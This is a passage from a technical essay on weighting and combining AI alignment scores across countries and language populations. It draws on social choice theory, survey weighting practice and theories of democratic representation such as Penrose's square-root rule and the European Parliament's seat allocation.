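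Researchers disagree about how serious it is to fail these tests. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that much of the failure is arithmetic. Where nearly everyone picks the top answer, answers vary little, so the questions correlate differently than they do elsewhere even if people understand them identically. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that key parts of this argument are conceptually and statistically wrong. In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) offer a mathematical proof of the arithmetic effect. Even if they are right that a failed test doesn't prove that people understand the questions differently, it doesn't show that they understand them the same way. Alignment scores are in a weaker position than the scales in this dispute because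 they usually compare answers one question at a time, and these tests need several questions about the same value.

### Which combining rules the scores can support

In the 1970s, welfare economists worked out how the choice of a combining rule depends on what can be compared. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no procedure meeting a few reasonable conditions can turn individual rankings into a collective one. In 1970, Amartya Sen asked what changes if we know more than rankings. He listed the ways of rewriting the numbers that lose no real information, and accepted only rules whose result stays the same under all of them.

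Suppose model V scores 0.80 in population F and 0.50 in population G, while model W scores 0.70 and 0.65. The two populations have equal weight. The table shows the mean and the minimum after each of three transformations of the scores, with the winner in bold.

| Change to the scores | Mean, V | Mean, W | Minimum, V | Minimum, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.650 | **0.675** | 0.500 | **0.650** |
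| Add 0.25 to G's scores | 0.775 | **0.800** | **0.750** | 0.700 |
| Cube all scores | **0.319** | 0.309 | 0.125 | **0.275** |
| Halve G's distances from 1 | **0.775** | 0.763 | **0.750** | 0.700 |

If only differences are comparable, we can say that G gains more from a switch to W than F loses, but not which of the two is better off. Adding 0.25 to all of G's scores then loses no information. The mean still picks W, but the minimum switches to V, so the minimum's choice depends on who is better off, which we don't know. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) proves that in this situation the plain sum is the only rule that treats everyone alike and meets two standard conditions: a model that is better for some and worse for nobody must rank higher, and the order of two models must not depend on a third model's scores. *Social Choice Theory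 and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains that weighted sums are also allowed if the rule doesn't have to treat everyone alike.

If only levels are comparable across populations, we can say which population is worse off but not by how much. Cubing every score then loses no information, because the scores stay in the same order. It can change how AI systems rank by mean score, but not how they rank by minimum score. Roberts shows that a rule that treats populations equally must depend on one fixed position in the order, such as the lowest or third-lowest score. Adding a mild fairness condition, that worse-off populations count at least as much as better-off ones, leads to ranking by the lowest score (maximin).

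In the last row, where neither levels nor differences are comparable, rescaling one population's scores reverses the ranking under both rules, and Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again. Sen showed that knowing the size of the differences within each population doesn't help, since the choice between two models gives only one difference per population and no way to compare it with another population's. Such rescaling can easily happen by accident. Dividing distances by the number of answer options instead of the number of steps between options, for instance, halves them on a yes-or-no question but reduces them by only a tenth on a ten-point one.

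If both levels and differences are comparable, we can use either the mean or the minimum, and choosing between them becomes an ethical question. Rules between the two, which give extra weight to low scores, can also need a meaningful zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that knowing only whether each population's score is above or below an acceptable threshold is enough for a head-count rule, which ranks models by how many populations fall below it.

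The theorems assume that alignment scores are comparable across populations, and using one formula for every population does not justify that assumption. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to say when it is justified. They call people's utilities comparable if there is a common unit, meaning some change in circumstances that raises everyone's utility by the same amount, such as an extra unit of a good that everyone values in the same way. A step on the answer scale is a common unit of distance, but it is doubtful that people everywhere mind it equally. One step on a question about divorce might matter a great deal in one country and very little in another. There is often more than one common unit, and different units can produce different rankings. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) therefore treats the choice of what to compare as a statement about how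 well a designer knows people's preferences.

### Dividing by the best attainable score

Normalisation, the usual remedy for unequal scales, rescales each population's scores separately, but giving scores the same endpoints doesn't make them comparable. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) rescaled World Values Survey averages to a range from 1 to 5 and compared them with models' advice on personal dilemmas, which two other models had graded from 1 to 5. On women's careers after marriage, India's average was 2.08, so advice graded 3.9 counts as 1.82 points too individualist. But the survey recorded agreement with a general statement, while the graders judged advice to one person, so the same number may not mean the same degree of individualism on both scales.

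A more promising idea is to divide each population's score by the best score any model could get there, so that a population isn't marked down for its internal disagreements. Suppose everyone in one population strongly agrees with a statement, while in another 60 percent strongly disagree and 40 percent strongly agree. A model has to give both populations the same single answer. Its highest possible score for the split population is 0.60, which it gets by strongly disagreeing, and its lowest is 0.40.

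| Model's answer | Unanimous | Split | Split, divided by 0.60 | Split, rescaled from worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disagree | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Agree | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Strongly agree | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

With the original scores, maximin picks "neither". Compared with "strongly agree", this lowers the unanimous population's score by 0.50 and raises the split population's by only 0.10. If we divide each population's scores by its best attainable score, maximin picks "agree", which gives both populations 0.75. This seems more reasonable, because the split population no longer determines the result merely because its best attainable score is low. But its new score of 0.75 doesn't show that 60 percent of its members strongly disagree with the model.

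The two populations' best answers are at opposite ends of the scale, so no single model can score 1 with both. A normalised global score below 1 therefore doesn't mean the developer could have done better. Checking that would require comparing the model with the best compromise any single model could reach.

"Attainable" also needs a definition. If a model may spread its answers, it can match the split population's distribution exactly and score 1, so dividing by that score changes nothing. If "attainable" means the best score among existing models, releasing a new model can change the order of two old ones. Sukiennik and colleagues avoid this by dividing a country's distance from the world average by the models' distance from that country, which gives 1.99 for the United States, 1.02 for India and 0.59 for Bangladesh. But if a country is almost exactly at the world average, any model that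 misses it even slightly would get a ratio near 0.

The last column goes further by rescaling each population's scores so that its worst is 0 and its best is 1. Maximin then picks "neither" again, but the mean is 0.50 for all five answers, although the original mean clearly favoured "strongly agree". The philosophical objection is that this method treats everyone's best outcome as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar.

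In a mean, multiplying a population's scores by a constant has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying its weight. Dividing by 0.60 raises the split population's influence by two thirds, and rescaling from worst to best multiplies it by five. Multiplying the populations' scores together instead of adding them would avoid this, since a change of unit then affects every model equally. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows this in a game where rescaling one player's payoffs changes a measure based on the sum but not one based on the product. But the product needs a trustworthy zero point. Halving G's distances from 1 in the earlier example, which moves the zero point, would reverse the product's ranking too. Anyone who normalises scores and then takes a mean should publish the resulting weights, because they can differ greatly from the ones chosen.

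## Setting the weights by population size, equally or in between

Population weighting and equal group weighting are the two ends of a continuous range. Many published averages use neither, because their weights depend on how many people a survey happened to interview or which languages had test data.

### One exponent connects the two usual schemes

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, wanted to know how well tools such as machine translation and speech synthesis served the speakers of some 6,500 languages. They scored each language between 0 and 1 and averaged the scores with weights that depend on a single exponent, τ (tau). If n_i is the number of people in population i, then

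weight of population i = n_i^τ / (sum of n_j^τ over all populations j)

Setting τ = 1 weights populations by size, and τ = 0 weights them equally, because every n_i^τ is then 1. Values in between give degressive proportionality, where larger populations get more weight in total but less per person.

In the running example with populations A to E, setting τ to 0.5 means taking the square root of each population's size. With sizes in millions, the roots are 24.5, 17.3, 8.9, 4.2 and 1.4, which add up to 56.4. Population A's weight is 24.5 / 56.4, or 43.4 percent.

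| | τ = 0 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A (600 million) | 20.0% | 32.2% | 43.4% | 60.0% |
| Weight of B (300 million) | 20.0% | 27.1% | 30.7% | 30.0% |
| Weight of C (80 million) | 20.0% | 19.5% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| Weight of D (18 million) | 20.0% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Weight of E (2 million) | 20.0% | 7.7% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Score of model X | 0.620 | 0.714 | 0.777 | 0.838 |
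| Score of model Y | 0.680 | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.709 |

At τ = 0.5, X leads Y by 0.777 to 0.716. Y leads when τ is below about 0.23, and X leads at every higher value. So people who disagree about whether τ should be 0.4 or 1 would still pick X.

For a given τ, the ratio between two populations' weights depends only on the ratio of their sizes. A is 300 times as large as E, so its weight is 300^τ times E's, which is 300 times at τ = 1 and about 17 times at τ = 0.5. But each member of E counts as much as about 17 members of A at τ = 0.5, and as much as 300 at τ = 0.

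The exponent also determines how much weight a population gains by being split. Before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, dividing a population into k equal parts multiplies its combined weight by k^(1−τ). Splitting A into three equal provinces therefore triples its weight at τ = 0 and raises it by 73 percent at τ = 0.5.

### How the exponent changes a developer's priorities

τ can change what the developer works on next even when it doesn't change which model scores highest. Raising a population's score to 1 would increase the global score by the population's weight times the difference between 1 and its current score. The table shows these increases for model X, assuming a score of 1 is attainable.

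| Possible gain in X's global score | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.020 | 0.043 | **0.060** |
| From B | 0.040 | 0.061 | **0.060** |
| From C | 0.080 | **0.063** | 0.032 |
| From D | 0.100 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| From E | **0.140** | 0.018 | 0.001 |

With population weighting, the developer should work on A or B, where the model already does best. At τ = 0.5, C is the top priority by a small margin, and with equal weighting, E is the top priority.

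Blasi and colleagues found the same kind of shift among real languages. When they emphasised the number of speakers, the top priorities were populous languages that existing technology generally served well, such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. When they balanced the number of speakers against treating languages equally, the priorities were populous but under-served languages, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and the even worse-served Kurdish, Urdu and Oromo. When they put more emphasis on treating languages equally, the top priorities were languages of small communities, such as Aimele, North Sami and Warlpiri.

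Equal weighting doesn't help a developer choose among languages that have no technology. These languages all have a score of 0 and the same weight, so they tie for highest priority, even if one has ten million speakers and another has ten thousand.

### Which exponents later researchers chose

*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) applies the formula to English and the 22 languages India officially recognises. It sets τ to 1 because of its "people-centric aim to measure benefit for all speakers". With the paper's speaker numbers, Hindi gets 44 percent of the weight and Bodo, which has 1.6 million speakers, gets 0.1 percent. Equal weighting would give each 4.3 percent. A score dominated by Hindi shows little about how evenly technology serves the languages, so the paper also reports a separate measure of inequality.

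*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a leaderboard for language technology, publishes averages for both population weighting (τ = 1) and equal weighting (τ = 0) instead of choosing one. For named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text), the average was 0.4489 with population weighting and 0.0067 with equal weighting.

Nearly the whole difference between the two averages comes from languages without results, which count as 0, although it looks as if the technology works well for large languages and terribly for small ones. The leaderboard supports 6,671 languages and had results for 60 of them, which are the first languages of 59 percent of the world's people. Dividing each average by the share of people or languages covered gives roughly 0.75 in both cases, so within those 60 languages, the larger ones hardly did better than the smaller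 ones.

Counting a missing language as 0 makes sense for a tool that doesn't exist in that language, but less sense for alignment, because a model still answers Tanzanians' questions when nobody has surveyed Tanzania. Scoring missing languages as 0 also lets the average rise without any system improving. When contributors added data and results for African languages, the equally weighted average for named entity recognition rose significantly. Song and colleagues want this effect because they hope to reward data collection, but it makes the average hard to interpret as a measure of quality.

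To rank the most under-served languages, they set τ to 0.4 as a compromise between serving all speakers and serving all languages. The top three for named entity recognition were Mandarin, Western Punjabi and Wu Chinese, and for question answering they were Portuguese, Japanese and Urdu. All six have very many speakers. At τ = 0.4, a language with 100 times as many speakers as another still gets 6.3 times the weight, so small languages seldom reach the top. A τ of 0.3 or 0.5 would fit the stated aim of balance equally well.

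### Who counts towards a population's size

The formula requires a population size, which researchers count in different ways. Khanuja and colleagues count everyone who speaks a language as a first, second or third language. Their 23 figures sum to 1.57 billion, more than India's population, because someone who speaks Tamil, English and Hindi is counted three times. English gets 8 percent of the weight this way, although very few Indians grow up speaking it. Song and colleagues count only first-language speakers and acknowledge that this disregards second-language speakers. Their method would give English almost no weight in India.

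When countries are weighted by population, the main question is which ages to count. The Global Flourishing Study, an international survey of wellbeing, weights countries by their adult population. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1* lists 56 million people aged 18 or over in Egypt and 69 million in Germany, so Germany gets 2.8 percent of the weight and Egypt 2.3 percent, even though Egypt has more inhabitants. Weighting by adults reduces the influence of countries with young populations, which is reasonable in a study of adults but harder to defend in a score for an AI system that teenagers also use.

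Giving a population a single figure also assumes that the system serves everyone in it equally well. Blasi and colleagues compared spoken varieties of the same language and found that question answering worked about 10 percent less well for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for Swahili speakers in Kenya.

### Weights that nobody chose

Pooling all of a survey's respondents gives each country a weight proportional to its sample size, which has little to do with its population. For its 2017–2022 round, the World Values Survey set an effective sample of 1,200 people for countries with more than 2 million inhabitants and 1,000 for smaller ones.

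Actual samples vary somewhat more. The World Values Survey's data file for China has 3,036 respondents, each representing about 458,827 people. The file for Uruguay has 1,000 respondents, each representing 3,485 people. China has 400 times as many people as Uruguay but only three times as many respondents. The whole round has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file* (2024). If all respondents were pooled, China would get 3.1 percent of the weight and Uruguay 1.0 percent. For these two countries, pooling has the same effect as setting τ to about 0.19, which would make Y the winner in the running example.

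Pooling can also give a group of small countries more weight than much larger ones. According to notes on early rounds of the World Values Survey in the catalogue of the IHSN, an international network for household surveys, the Nordic and Baltic countries would together outweigh India, China, the United States and Russia. Spain's 1990 sample was so much larger than most others that the survey's researchers reduced its weight.

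Votes cause a similar problem. Some public leaderboards rank models by users' votes on which of two models' answers is better. If ten enthusiasts cast 100 votes each and 990 other people cast one each, the enthusiasts have just over half of the total weight. Limiting the number of votes per person would fix this, but people who never visit the site would still have no weight.

By default, an average over languages gives the same weight to every language with a dataset and none to the rest. When Blasi and colleagues did their study, the established tests for question answering covered 17 languages, and those for judging whether one sentence follows from another covered 15. They also found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Datasets probably follow a similar pattern, so a plain average over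 the available languages would tend to favour wealthy populations.

### Weighting by current users

A developer might prefer to weight each population by how many of its members use the system, since users are the people its answers affect directly. The result is the expected score for a randomly chosen user, which is useful for monitoring a product.

As a global score, it leaves out anyone who has no internet access, can't afford the system, lives where it is unavailable or doesn't use AI for the purpose in question. Chupilkin cites a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute in which 10 percent of respondents had used an AI chatbot for news in the previous week. If a score for answers about the news counted only these users, the other 90 percent of respondents would have no influence on it.

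The most troubling omission is the people who tried the system and left because it served them badly. Suppose 40 percent of population A use model X, as do 20 percent of B, 10 percent of C, 5 percent of D and 1 percent of E. Weighting by users gives A a weight of 78 percent and X a score of 0.872, compared with 0.838 when weighting by population. If half of C's users stop using X, its score rises to 0.875, although it serves nobody better. If everyone outside A stopped using it, the score would be 0.90.

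Usage weighting also complicates comparisons between models. Their users differ, so each model would have its own weights, and one could score higher simply because its users are easier to match. Researchers can avoid this by applying the same fixed weights to both models. Weighting by messages instead of users would bring back the problem of the ten enthusiasts.

### How survey organisations weight their data

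Survey organisations first make each country's sample resemble its population, and then decide how much the country should count. They have long kept these two tasks separate, though they are easy to confuse.

The European Social Survey does this in three steps. First, a design weight corrects for unequal chances of selection. In many countries, interviewers pick one person at each sampled address, so someone who lives alone is twice as likely to be selected as someone in a household of two adults. Post-stratification then adjusts the sample for age, gender, education and region. In an Austrian example in Kaminska's *Guide to Using Weights and Sample Design Indicators with ESS Data* (2020), weighting reduced the share of people who never use the internet from 19.5 to 16.6 percent and raised the share who use it every day from 52.5 to 57.8 percent.

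Post-stratification removes errors in other answers only to the extent that those answers are related to the four variables. For example, if religious people of every age and education level are less willing to be interviewed, they will still be under-represented.

The last step sets each country's influence. The European Social Survey's *Weighting* page gives this formula for the weight of each respondent:

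population weight = people aged 15 or over / (number of respondents × 10,000)

If two countries each have 1,500 respondents, each respondent gets a population weight of 0.6 in the country with 9 million people aged 15 or over and 3.6 in the country with 54 million. Dividing by 10,000 only keeps the numbers small. The European Social Survey warns that combined figures may over-represent small countries without this weight. Multiplying the population weight by the post-stratification weight gives the "analysis weight", which Kaminska recommends for every analysis by default. Following this advice for a European alignment score would mean using τ = 1, but Wightman and colleagues left the population weight out.

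Population weights, however, have no effect on a country's own average, because they are the same for everyone within that country. QoG's *Population Weight*, a codebook entry from the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, recommends them for averages over a whole multi-country sample but describes them as unnecessary for comparing one country with another.

Population weights also make the result less precise. Suppose a survey interviews 1,000 people in each of the five populations in the running example, and individual scores vary equally within each. With equal weighting, the global mean is as precise as a simple average over 5,000 people. With population weighting, it is only as precise as one over about 2,190 people (1,000 divided by the sum of the squared weights), because the 1,000 respondents from A carry 60 percent of the weight. Interviewing more people in A would remedy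 this, but survey organisations do so only to a limited extent.

Other organisations lean towards equal weights. Besides population weights, the World Values Survey offers weights that scale every country's sample to 1,000 or 1,500 people, which gives each country equal weight. The notes in the IHSN catalogue describe a weight that favours populous countries so that pooled results "more closely approximate global reality". Users of the survey therefore have to choose between equal weights and population weights.

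The AmericasBarometer (2025), a survey of public opinion in the Americas, typically gives each country's survey in a given year equal weight by scaling it to 1,500 respondents. When researchers pool several years, a country surveyed ten times counts ten times as much as one surveyed once, so the result of equal weighting depends on whether the unit is a country or a single survey.

Among commercial and non-profit pollsters, practice also varies:

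- Gallup interviews about 1,000 people in most of the more than 150 countries and areas it covers. According to Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026), its weights are intended for estimates within a country. Its 2023 survey had 3,009 respondents in India and 1,000 in Singapore, so anyone who pooled them with only these weights would greatly under-represent India. The Global Flourishing Study added population weights based on Gallup's own population estimates, which gave India 39.6 percent of the total and Hong Kong 0.3 percent.
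- Pew usually reports the median across the countries in a poll. Each country counts once, and the size of the gap between the middle country and those at either end has no effect.
- Ipsos publishes a "global country average", which is a plain mean over countries that it does not adjust for population.

### Equal weights at more than one level

Equal weights at one level can create unequal weights at another, as in Chupilkin's explicitly unweighted world average of answers about the war in Ukraine. A country's score is the plain average over its official languages for which the study had results. Irish therefore counts as much as English in Ireland's score, although far fewer people there use it every day. Countries with the same official languages get the same score, so a language that is official in twenty countries affects the world average far more than one that is official in a single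 country.

To test how much the choice of unit matters, Chupilkin merged countries with identical sets of languages and recalculated the results. The correlation between the models' answers and public favourability towards Russia rose from 0.569 to 0.644, and the correlation with countries' failure to support Ukraine in United Nations votes rose from 0.384 to 0.448. Anyone who publishes an equally weighted score could run a similar test with little effort.

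In the table below, n stands for the number of people in a population.

| Scheme | Weight per group | Weight per person | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population weighting (τ = 1) | Proportional to n | Same for everyone | Small populations barely affect the score |
| Square root of population (τ = 0.5) | Proportional to √n | Proportional to 1/√n | Splitting a population still increases its weight |
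| Equal group weighting (τ = 0) | Same for every group | Proportional to 1/n | A tiny population counts as much as a huge one |
| One per respondent | Proportional to sample size | Proportional to sample size divided by n | Countries with large samples dominate |
| One per vote | Proportional to votes cast | Number of votes the person cast | Heavy users dominate |
| One per language with a dataset | Same if a dataset exists, otherwise 0 | Proportional to 1/n, or 0 without a dataset | Languages without data disappear |
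| Current users | Proportional to number of users | Same for every user, 0 for everyone else | The score can rise when badly served people leave |

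## What theories of democratic representation say about the weights

Political unions faced the choice between population weighting and equal group weighting long before AI researchers did, because they had to decide how many votes to give states of very different sizes. Philosophers, economists and judges have developed arguments about this, but those arguments are about votes, and some of them don't hold for scores.

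### Equal persons or equal peoples

"One person, one vote" supports population weighting. Where people live doesn't make their interests more or less important, so living in a small state shouldn't give anyone a larger say. The US Supreme Court took this view in *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), a case about Alabama's legislature, when it required that each citizen have an "equally effective voice" in elections. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, link the principle to anonymity, the condition that a result may depend only on which votes people cast, regardless of who cast them.

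The defence of equal group weighting treats peoples as the units to be represented. A people with its own language, laws and institutions governs itself, however small it is. If votes followed population alone, a few large countries could set the terms for everyone else. On this view, Iceland has a claim to an equal vote as a country, whatever its population.

One of Alabama's plans gave every county one state senator, and its defenders pointed to the US Senate, where every state has two. The Supreme Court rejected the comparison because the states had been sovereign before they formed the union, while the counties never had been. Anyone who wants to weight populations equally in a global score must similarly decide whether those populations are more like states or more like counties.

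Real institutions weight populations very differently. The last column of the table shows how much more weight a person in the smallest member has than a person in the largest.

| Institution | Rule | Largest and smallest member | Weight per person, smallest relative to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | One vote per state | India and Tuvalu | More than 100,000 times |
| US Senate | Two seats per state | California and Wyoming | About 67 times |
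| European Parliament | 6 to 96 seats per country | Germany and Malta | About 9 times |
| US Electoral College | Two votes per state, plus a number based on population | California and Wyoming | About 3.7 times |

The 97 smallest members of the General Assembly form a majority, although fewer than a tenth of the world's people live in them. But most of the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations, so India loses little by having the same vote as Tuvalu. The US Senate also represents states equally, and it does pass binding laws, but only with the agreement of the House of Representatives, where seats follow population. Similarly, the European Union's treaties have citizens represented directly in the Parliament and states represented by their governments in the Council (European Council, 2023). A global score that uses only equal group weighting has no counterpart to the House or the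 Parliament.

### The European Parliament's compromise

The European Parliament combines both ideas in one chamber. The treaty requires degressive proportionality, with at least 6 and at most 96 seats per country. In the current term, Germany has one member for every 871,000 people, Sweden one for every 504,000 and Malta one for every 96,000.

Degressive proportionality only narrows the choice of exponent τ, since every value between 0 and 1 satisfies it. Germany has 146 times as many people as Malta and 16 times as many seats in the European Parliament, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.56. Comparing Germany with France gives a τ of about 0.86. No single exponent fits because the seats weren't calculated from one. Pukelsheim and Grimmett (2018), in *Degressive Representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019–2024*, report that the allocation for the 2019 elections came from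 "haggling and bargaining behind closed doors". The European Council has asked the Parliament to propose an "objective, fair, durable and transparent" method by the end of 2026. In May, the responsible committee was still considering one, according to the European Commission (2026).

Mathematicians have proposed simple formulas for allocating parliamentary seats. *A 700-seat no-loss composition for the 2019 European Parliament* (2017) gives every country 5 base seats plus one for every 890,000 citizens, rounded up. It caps each country at 96 seats and makes adjustments so that no country loses seats. Amendments collected in Parltrack's *Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament* show that members of the Parliament have also discussed adding seats in proportion to the square root of population.

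A formula with base seats is easy to apply to alignment scores, because it mixes the two usual weightings. For 27 countries, the base seats make up 135 of the 700 seats, or 19 percent. Ignoring the cap and the adjustments, the corresponding global score is

global score = 0.19 × mean with equal group weighting + 0.81 × mean with population weighting

In the running example, this mixture gives model X a score of 0.80 and model Y 0.70. Population E gets 4 percent of the weight instead of 0.2 percent. Y would come first only if the equal part made up more than about 68 percent of the total weight. The mixture is easier to explain to the public than an exponent but, as with any τ below 1, a population can gain weight by splitting. If it splits into three, it gets three sets of base seats.

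### Whether groups have claims of their own

Equal weights for peoples make most sense if a people can have a claim beyond the sum of its members' claims. Political philosophers disagree about whether it can. The best-known defender of special rights for minorities is Will Kymlicka, who calls them "group-differentiated rights". Modern states run on the language and culture of their dominant groups, so members of other groups face barriers the majority doesn't notice. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka argues that people need a secure culture to make meaningful choices about their lives. A minority can lose that security through ordinary majority decisions, so treating its members as equals may require language rights or self-government.

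According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandran Kukathas, a libertarian critic, would rather have the state tolerate minorities and leave them alone. He holds that only individuals have fundamental claims, and that groups form and dissolve partly in response to the rights a state grants. Similarly, if every population got the same weight in scoring, people would have a reason to present themselves as a separate population. Brian Barry, an egalitarian critic, argued that a law that applies equally to everyone isn't unfair just because it is harder on some people's beliefs than on others'. Other critics object that Kymlicka treats cultures as more fixed and uniform than they are.

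The dispute is less of a clash between groups and individuals than it first seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* distinguishes rights that individual members hold, such as help in their own language when they vote, from rights that the group itself holds. Equal group weighting belongs to the second kind, since Luxembourg's share of the total stays the same whoever lives there and however many people it has. But Kymlicka's main argument is about what individual members need. It supports extra concern for people whom a system built around the majority serves badly, and those people don't always live in small populations. For example, model Y already serves population D better than population A, scoring 0.80 in D and 0.70 in A, yet equal group weighting gives each member of D 33 times the weight of a member of A.

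### Penrose and the square root

A mathematical argument also supports giving small countries more weight per person, without assuming that groups have claims. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose published it in 1946, during discussions about the design of the United Nations. He wanted every citizen to have the same chance of deciding the outcome when each country casts a single yes-or-no vote.

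For one citizen to decide the outcome, the citizen's vote must tip the country, and the country's vote must then tip the assembly. Penrose assumed that people vote independently and are equally likely to say yes or no, as if they were tossing coins. A citizen tips a country of n voters when the others split evenly, and Kurz and colleagues give the approximate probability of that:

probability of tipping the country = √(2 / (πn))

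A voter's chance of tipping a national vote is about 1 in 1,250 in a country with a million voters and about 1 in 2,500 in one with four million. A citizen of the larger country therefore has half the chance, not a quarter. To make up for this, the larger country should tip the assembly twice as often as the smaller one, which roughly means giving it twice the weight. In general, weights should be proportional to the square root of population, or τ = 0.5.

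The European Union's Council of Ministers used to weight its members' votes roughly by the square root of their populations. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) write that population raised to the power 0.48 describes the weights under the Treaty of Nice well. They add that politicians have invoked Penrose when it suited them, most notoriously Poland's president and prime minister in the negotiations over the Treaty of Lisbon.

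The weak point is the assumption that people vote as if they were tossing coins. If a million people did that, each side would get between 49.9 and 50.1 percent of the vote about 95 times out of 100. Real votes are rarely that close, because people in the same country read the same news and live under the same government.

### Barberà and Jackson's three countries

In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) looked for the weights that maximize the total benefit to all citizens, rather than those that give everyone equal influence, as Penrose had. They assumed that each country has one representative who votes yes or no.

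In one theory of democratic representation, a country's weight should equal its expected surplus, meaning the number of citizens expected to agree with their representative's vote minus the number expected to disagree. If 62 percent of a country favour yes and 38 percent favour no, the surplus is 24 percent of its population, which is the country's net gain if yes wins. The assembly sees only the vote and not the percentages, so the best it can do is use the expected surplus.

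Suppose three countries have 1, 1 and 3 inhabitants. Each person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of everyone else, and gets +1 if their preferred option wins and −1 if it loses. A country's surplus is the size of its majority minus the size of its minority, so it is always 1 in a country with one inhabitant. The inhabitants of the largest country all agree a quarter of the time, for a surplus of 3, and split two to one the rest of the time, for a surplus of 1. Its expected surplus is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, so the best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5.

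Under proportional weights of 1, 1 and 3, the large country decides everything. Its inhabitants expect a total benefit of 1.5, while the other two people win as often as they lose, so the total is 1.5. With weights of 1, 1 and 1.5, any two countries can outvote the third:

| Who votes together | How often | Expected total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All three countries | 25% | 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| The large country and one small one | 50% | 1.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5 |
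| The two small countries against the large one | 25% | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 |

The average is 1.75, which is better than 1.5. Proportional weights do worse because they count a two-to-one vote in the large country as if all three inhabitants agreed.

The best weights give the largest total benefit but can divide it unequally. With these weights, each person in a small country has an expected benefit of 0.5, and each person in the large country has only 0.25. If the large country has seven inhabitants, its best weight rises to about 2.19, which is more than the two small countries have together. The large country then wins every vote, and the expected benefit in the small countries falls to zero.

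### When the best weights are proportional

Applying this to real countries requires knowing how much their citizens agree with each other. In Barberà and Jackson's block model, a country consists of equally large blocks of citizens, such as farmers or union members. Everyone in a block has the same preference, which is independent of the preferences of other blocks.

If blocks have the same size everywhere, a larger country has more of them, and their disagreements partly cancel. The best weight is 1 for a country with one block, 1.5 for three, 1.875 for five and about 2.19 for seven. For large numbers of blocks, it grows with the square root of the number. If every country has the same number of blocks, a larger country has larger blocks, and the best weights are proportional to population.

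With blocks of a million people, Germany would have 83 blocks and a weight of 7.3, and France 59 blocks and a weight of 6.2. Germany would get 18 percent more weight than France, although it had about 41 percent more people. Barberà and Jackson found that these weights accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the Treaty of Nice's voting weights, compared with 81 percent for weights proportional to population. The draft European constitution of 2003 used proportional weights. Which treaty did better depends on how opinions cluster. Barberà and Jackson suspected that the real pattern was somewhere between the two that would favor each treaty, since Malta surely has more than one block but fewer than Germany.

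Later work mostly favours proportional weights, because the square-root rule fails if the whole country shares even a slight tendency. If a million people each choose a side by tossing a coin, the majority's expected surplus over the minority is about 800 people. If a common influence makes each person 51 percent likely to take the same side, the expected surplus is about 20,000, and it doubles whenever the population doubles. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) concludes that Penrose's rule "lacks robustness". The square-root rule still holds in the model with blocks of fixed size, but only because nothing in that model influences the whole country at once.

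### Diminishing returns to getting one's way

Barberà and Jackson assume that a person's hundredth win is worth as much as their first. *Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2013) instead assumes that people care about how often collective decisions match their wishes, and that each further match is worth less to someone who already gets their way most of the time.

Suppose that a small country has 2 million people and a large one 3 million, that the citizens of each always agree among themselves, and that the two countries disagree on half of all issues. Under majority rule, the large country always gets its way, and the small one does only when the two agree, which is half the time. If every match between a citizen's view and the decision is worth the same, majority rule is the best arrangement, because it satisfies 3 million people instead of 2 million in each disagreement.

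If the value of getting one's way grows with the logarithm of how often it happens, going from 50 to 60 percent is worth more than going from 90 to 100 percent. Total value is highest when the small country wins one disagreement in five, so that it gets its way 60 percent of the time and the large one 90 percent. If only the worst-off citizens matter, each country should win half of the disagreements, so that both get their way 75 percent of the time.

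For many countries that vote independently of one another, the result is a formula:

best weight of a country ∝ population × value of one more match to each of its citizens

Citizens of large countries get their way more often. If each additional decision that matches a citizen's preferences is worth less to them than the last, the weights are degressively proportional, meaning that larger countries get more weight in total but less per person. If each match is worth the same, the weights are proportional to population. If only the worst-off citizens count, every country gets the same weight.

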